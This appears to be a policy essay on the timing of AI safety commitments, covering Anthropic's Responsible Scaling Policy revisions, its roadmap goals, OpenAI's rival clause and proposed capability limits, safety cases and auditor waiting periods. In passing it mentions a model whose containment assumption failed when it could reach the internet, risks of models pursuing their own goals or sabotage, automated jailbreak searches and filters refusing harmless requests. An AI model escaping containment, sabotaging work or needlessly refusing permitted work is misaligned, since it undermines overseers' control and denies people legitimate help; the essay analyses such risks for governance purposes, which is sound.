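These cases suggest several signs of bad timing, though each sign can have another cause.

| Sign | Likely error | Example | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency pause | Too late | OpenAI, August and September 2026 | The company had planned to pause if a test gave warning |
| Requirement weakened just before it applies | Too late | Anthropic's security standard, May 2025 | The original requirement was impractical |
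| Needless refusals | Too early | Harmless sequences in *BioFirewall* | The filter or the model's training is too crude |
| Lost credibility | Too early | GPT-2 | Critics ignored the company's stated doubts |
| Protection against the wrong threat | Too early | OpenAI's cyber plan, December 2025 | The threat is real, but another one arrived first |

An emergency pause is stronger evidence that safeguards were late when one has just failed. OpenAI's framework already required the company to hold back a model rated Critical, so part of the August slowdown followed a plan. The September pause began because an assumption in a safety case had turned out to be false.

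When a company weakens a requirement, the date of the change matters most. If it relaxes a rule a year before any model comes near the threshold, it may have learned that the rule was badly written, but that explanation is harder to believe when the change comes eight days before a launch. Anthropic's February 2026 decision to drop its commitment to pause training raises the same question, on a larger scale, about why the company made the change.

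Refusals are needless only if the model without safeguards could not have helped an attacker, and a laboratory trial takes too long to establish that for each new model. A company can instead keep the filter narrow, offer exemptions to people it has vetted, and publish how often the filter blocks harmless requests in the professions it affects most. If complaints come mainly from biologists, for example, the average refusal rate across all users will not show how often they are refused.

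OpenAI's cyber plan was early in addressing misuse but late in containing models in training. Work on misuse was well under way in December 2025, while much of the work on containment began only after July 2026. A single date for "cyber safeguards" would have hidden this difference. For each stage of a model's life, it is more useful to record both the date when the company could no longer rule out the danger and the date when the matching safeguard was working.

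On that measure, Anthropic's protections against misuse were on time rather than early. Its rule required them as soon as the company could not rule out the danger, and it activated them the day it released the model. They look early only if the standard is proof that the model was dangerous, which Anthropic still did not have nine months later.

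## Making public promises about future models

In May 2025, Anthropic switched on protections against the use of its models for weapons to keep a promise it had made 20 months earlier, when none of its models needed them. The promise was an if-then commitment, in which a company agrees to take a specified precaution if a future model reaches a specified ability. A company can make this commitment without knowing when that model will exist.

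A company that promises to add a safeguard once a model has a certain ability is assuming that tests can show when the model has it, that someone will have worked out how to build the safeguard by then, and that the company will be able to wait until it is ready. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that some of its assumptions had been wrong and dropped the best-known part of its policy.

### What Anthropic expected from its promise

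In the May 2025 version, Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic ..." without adequate protections. If the protections were not ready, the company would have to pause.

Anthropic hoped that the policy would make its own staff treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and that other companies would copy it. When a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic would use its test results to persuade rivals and governments to act too. It knew that a single company probably could not build the protections for the highest levels, and hoped governments would be ready to help by the time they were needed.

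Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it could not tell what safeguards such models would need. Waiting avoided a bad guess, but it meant Anthropic would have to write the stricter standards just when those standards might delay its own products.

The first two hopes largely came true. Anthropic credits the policy with speeding up its work on filters. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that later published similar frameworks. They also note that laws in California, New York and the European Union drew on these frameworks.

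### The assumptions that failed

Anthropic had expected to know when a model crossed a threshold, but its biology tests left it unsure. That uncertainty weakened its case for asking the rest of the industry to adopt stronger protections too.

It had also expected governments to act as the danger became clearer. By early 2026 they were putting more weight on competitiveness and economic growth, and safety proposals had made little progress at the federal level in the United States.

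Anthropic could not build the highest protections, such as RAND's SL5 security, alone. It could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

Anthropic correctly expected rapid progress in what models could do. These errors were about measurement, politics and its own reach, which are harder to extrapolate than compute.

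### What replaced the pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks every leading developer should do. Anthropic promises to keep at least its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. It now only recommends that the industry adopt security strong enough to stop state hackers from stealing model weights.

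The new policy also requires a risk report every three to six months. Each report explains how dangerous Anthropic's models are and why the company decided to go ahead with them. It also covers models used only inside the company if they add significant risk. The other addition is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with target dates. Anthropic grades its progress towards the goals but does not treat them as binding.

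Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. It clarified in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. Version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can appoint some of the company's directors, to request an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, keeps the recommendations, the roadmap and the reports.

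### How the roadmap's dated goals turned out

Anthropic logs every change to the roadmap and keeps the original wording of old goals. The table tracks six goals that had target dates in 2026 or on January 1, 2027.

| Goal | First target date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Start ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two projects under way by 2 April |
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March |
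| First phase of a mock research site with extreme security | 15 May 2026 | Postponed to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
| Prototype that checks which weights produced an answer | 30 September 2026 | Achieved |
| Systematic checks that Claude follows its constitution, the document describing how it should behave | 1 October 2026 | Partly done, and retired on 19 October |
| Automated search for jailbreaks | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October 2026 |

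This is a good record, and the weaker results are easy to find in the log. Anthropic postponed the mock research site ten days before it was due, to move people to more urgent security work. The finished prototype left out most of the physical security in the original plan. In the constitution project, the company stopped routine checks of its training data because they found nothing that its existing reviews had missed. It also tested its arguments about the model's alignment less thoroughly than it had intended.

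Anthropic sets the goals and judges the results. It published enough detail about the jailbreak search for readers to follow its judgement. The automated system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons, and took one or two days, compared with weeks or months for the human contests. But the comparisons covered only biological weapons filters, while the goal also included chemical ones.

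Some goals are almost impossible to miss. For example, Anthropic's goal is to either publish a proposal by 15 January 2027 on how governments could control the pace of AI development or explain by then why it decided not to. A goal like this makes the company report back, but meeting it is little evidence that the company can deliver a difficult safeguard on time.

Anthropic thinks its models might be able to do the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. Its broadest security goal, a long list of improvements across the company, has a target date of 1 July 2027, which could be up to six months after models reach that level. The roadmap does not require the company to hold back a model until the improvements are ready.

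### The dispute over the dropped pause

Critics say people relied on the old promise to pause. Williams and Freund report that many readers took it as binding and that Anthropic did not correct them. Karnofsky, the employee who led the rewrite, describes the pause as an implied commitment, but others think it was stronger. Some people may have made important decisions because of it. Amodei writes that many recruits joined the company because it was known for some responsible practice.

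The timing of the change strengthens the criticism. Under the old policy, if a model could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to show how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Version 3.0 removed that requirement in February 2026, two weeks after Anthropic admitted that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had reached this level. It also replaced the threshold with a higher one, at which AI compresses two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Anthropic had not stopped studying the danger, since it did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

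Even the higher threshold may be close if METR was right in November that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updates to the thresholds for AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. An outsider checking whether a model has crossed one therefore has to find out which wording applied at the time.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi argues that almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models remain. Anthropic promises to make a good argument for a release, and then judges that argument itself.

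Anthropic's defenders answer that the old promise distorted its safety work. Staff had a strong reason to find that a model had not crossed a threshold, because declaring that it had could trigger a long pause. The public might then think the risk was lower than it was. Karnofsky also emphasised how much effort the ASL-3 protections had taken and said that sufficient regulation did not look likely.

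Their other main argument is that a pause by one company would not make the world safer. More careless developers could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose influence and the means to do safety research. Whether this is right depends on how rivals respond. Suppose four companies each have an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster over the next few years. The chance of at least one disaster is

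1 − 0.95^4 ≈ 18.5%

If one company stops and the others carry on as before, the chance falls to 14.3%. The pause reduces the total risk unless the risk from each remaining company rises to at least 6.6%, about a third more than before. That could happen if the others had depended heavily on the paused company's safety research, or if they rushed to win its customers. This is possible, but Anthropic would need evidence of an effect that large.

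Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later became more positive. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and the old policy already allowed it to weaken its protections if rivals did not have similar ones. They thought Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use that exception, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the last option because it was honest, and thought the risk reports and the roadmap partly made up for the loss of the promise.

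They also worried that other companies would weaken their own promises without adding anything in return. They wanted Anthropic to campaign harder for regulation if it thought the problem needed collective action, and to make more promises that did not depend on rivals, such as a promise to assign a minimum number of staff to the roadmap's goals.

Anthropic has since moved some way towards this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for slower progress in AI capabilities. In November he outlined a law that would require risk assessments and outside evaluators, and limit how fast AI may improve itself. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. The pause in general releases that Eadicicco reported the same month suggests a company can hold back products without waiting for its rivals.

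That pause doesn't settle the argument, because it affected releases rather than development. Anthropic also chose it freely, so nobody outside the company could have counted on it beforehand. Williams and Freund are right that an honest policy is better than a promise the company would not keep. But they leave out another option, a pause with a fixed maximum length. Anthropic could have promised that with a much better idea of what it would have to give up.

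### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions in response to a rival only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version had a much broader exception, which allowed Anthropic to lower its protections if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic would put significant effort into persuading the US government to act.

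OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* added a similar clause in April 2025. If a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm that the danger has changed and judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully add to that danger. It must also announce publicly that it is relaxing them and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

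Requiring an announcement is useful because it gives outsiders a chance to object. But OpenAI decides whether the rival's model is dangerous and how much its own change adds to the risk. Requiring stronger safeguards than the rival's also gives little protection if the rival has almost none.

Under its current policy, Anthropic instead starts from weaker protections and adds to them if other companies do so or if it has a clear lead. It also promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's more effective safeguard when the cost is similar. A rival's good example can then raise standards, but no company will improve if they all wait for one another.

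California law limits some of this freedom by holding large developers to the frameworks they publish. But OpenAI (2026) says its *Preparedness Framework*, which is separate from its legal one, includes practices that go beyond legal requirements, and the company can change those more easily.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

If companies can't risk being careful alone, they could agree to stop at the same point. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become compared with people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards.

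OpenAI wants to measure progress by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. If L is the average error per token, then

perplexity = e^L

The planned 1.8-trillion-weight model described earlier had a predicted error of 1.868, which gives a perplexity of about 6.5 (lower is better). This means that, on average, its uncertainty about the next token would be equivalent to a choice among 6.5 equally likely tokens.

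Two companies can compare their scores only if they measure them the same way. If one company's tokens are 20% longer, an equally good model will have an error of about 2.24 per token and a perplexity of 9.4. They could avoid this by measuring the error per character on the same text, one that neither had used for training.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientific officer, thinks that perplexity does not track a model's full range of abilities well and that companies could game it, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race, Proposes Shared Progress Metric* (2026). A limit on perplexity might encourage them to put more effort into training after the main run, as OpenAI did with its reasoning models. Anthropic prefers to compare several measures, though it has shared some of its perplexity scores.

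OpenAI would base the first limit on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI did not say where that limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. For now, the limit is a proposal that other companies have not yet promised to follow.

### Safety cases before training continues

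A company can also promise to make a safety case, explaining why the next step is safe, before taking it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to industries in which failures can be deadly. Each safety case applies to a particular setting, so one that covers customers using a model doesn't automatically cover training it.

The safety documents that OpenAI proposed in September don't have to be full safety cases. The company described those as a goal to work towards, because each increase in capability can bring new behaviour that is harder to predict than a fault in an aircraft. Its proposal doesn't require developers to forecast when a danger will arrive, since they have to make their safety argument before each training run continues.

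However, the argument itself can contain a bad forecast, like OpenAI's assumption that its model could not reach the internet.

Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a highly capable model is safe, so reviewers would have to rely on loose judgement while under heavy pressure to let development continue. He also thinks that a promise to stop later is hard to believe, and that a sudden stop might leave too little time for an international agreement. He would rather slow development now, for example by barring companies from using AI models less than six months old for AI research.

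These are good reasons not to use safety cases as the only restraint. They are weaker reasons not to write safety cases at all, because a written argument lets people see which assumption failed. After September, OpenAI knew it had to check its network isolation.

### What outsiders can check

A fixed waiting period depends less on judgement. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer send an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies a model's exact weights. The developer would then wait a set number of days before using that version for anything except safety tests. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one named version.

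Another forum post, *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), proposes that companies promise to spend a quarter of their compute on safety once a model scores 205 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. GPT-6 Astra scored 169. Five points used to correspond to one doubling of METR's time horizon. If that ratio held, the remaining 36 points would take about 26 months at the latest doubling time of 3.6 months, or 50 months at the older one of seven. The promise would take effect sooner if progress were faster. OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute to the Superalignment team did not tie each part of the spending to such a trigger.

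| Promise | What fixes the date | Who can change it | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy before 2026 | A model's test results | Anthropic | Published results, but not whether the tests missed something |
| Anthropic's roadmap | The calendar | Anthropic | The target date and every logged change |
| OpenAI's rival clause | A rival's release | OpenAI | The rival's model and OpenAI's announcement |
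| OpenAI's shared limits | A perplexity score and evidence of safeguards | Not decided | Published scores, but no agreed limit yet |
| OpenAI's safety documents | The next stage of training | OpenAI | Whatever OpenAI publishes or shows to reviewers |
| annawang's waiting period | The day the auditor receives the hash | Lawmakers | The auditor's record of the wait |

Outsiders can check a calendar date more easily than test results, which require them to trust the tester. A company can use test results to decide when a precaution begins, and set a date after which it may no longer delay or revise that precaution.

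### Rewriting a vague promise

Suppose a company publishes this sentence: "We will have appropriate safeguards in place before our models can give dangerous help with chemistry." Nobody outside the company can tell what counts as "appropriate" or "dangerous", or what the company will do if the safeguards aren't ready in time. A more useful version might read as follows.

| Part of the promise | New wording |
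|---|---|
| Early trigger | Every three months, an outside laboratory will measure how much of a harmless substitute task beginners can complete with our best model. If they complete a third of the steps, we will start building a chemistry filter at once. |
| Release trigger | If they complete two-thirds, or the laboratory cannot rule this out, we will not release the model generally until the filter passes the laboratory's published test. |
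| Fallback if the danger comes early | We will hold the model back completely for up to 120 days. After that, we may offer it only to customers we have vetted until the filter passes. |
| Fallback if the danger comes late | If no model has reached a third by 1 January 2029, the laboratory will report whether its test still measures the danger. |
| Review date | We will review this promise on 1 June 2027 and every June after that. We will publish any weakening 90 days before it takes effect, and it will not apply to a model that the laboratory has already begun to test. |

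The company can check these numbers against its forecast. Going from a third of the steps to two-thirds quadruples the odds of success, from 1:2 to 2:1, which takes a year if the odds double every six months. In the worst case, a model passes the early trigger just after a test. The company then loses three months before the next test and another month while the laboratory runs it. That leaves eight months, which is just enough time to build the filter.

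If the odds double every four months instead, the filter will be four months late. The company then holds the model back for the full 120 days, which costs about $120 million at the earlier example's $30 million a month. If the odds double every three months, the filter will be six months late, and for the last two months only vetted customers can use the model.

The promise holds even if a rival releases an unprotected model in the meantime. The company can accept this more easily than an open-ended pause, because it knows when it can start selling to vetted customers. But if the filter never passes its test, the general release will never happen, so the company should publish the test early enough for experts to object if it is impossible to pass.

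The notice period applies only to changes that weaken the promise, so the company can fix a dangerous gap immediately. Under this rule, Anthropic could not have loosened its security standard eight days before it launched Claude Opus 4. It would have had to announce the change in February 2025, while outsiders had time to object.
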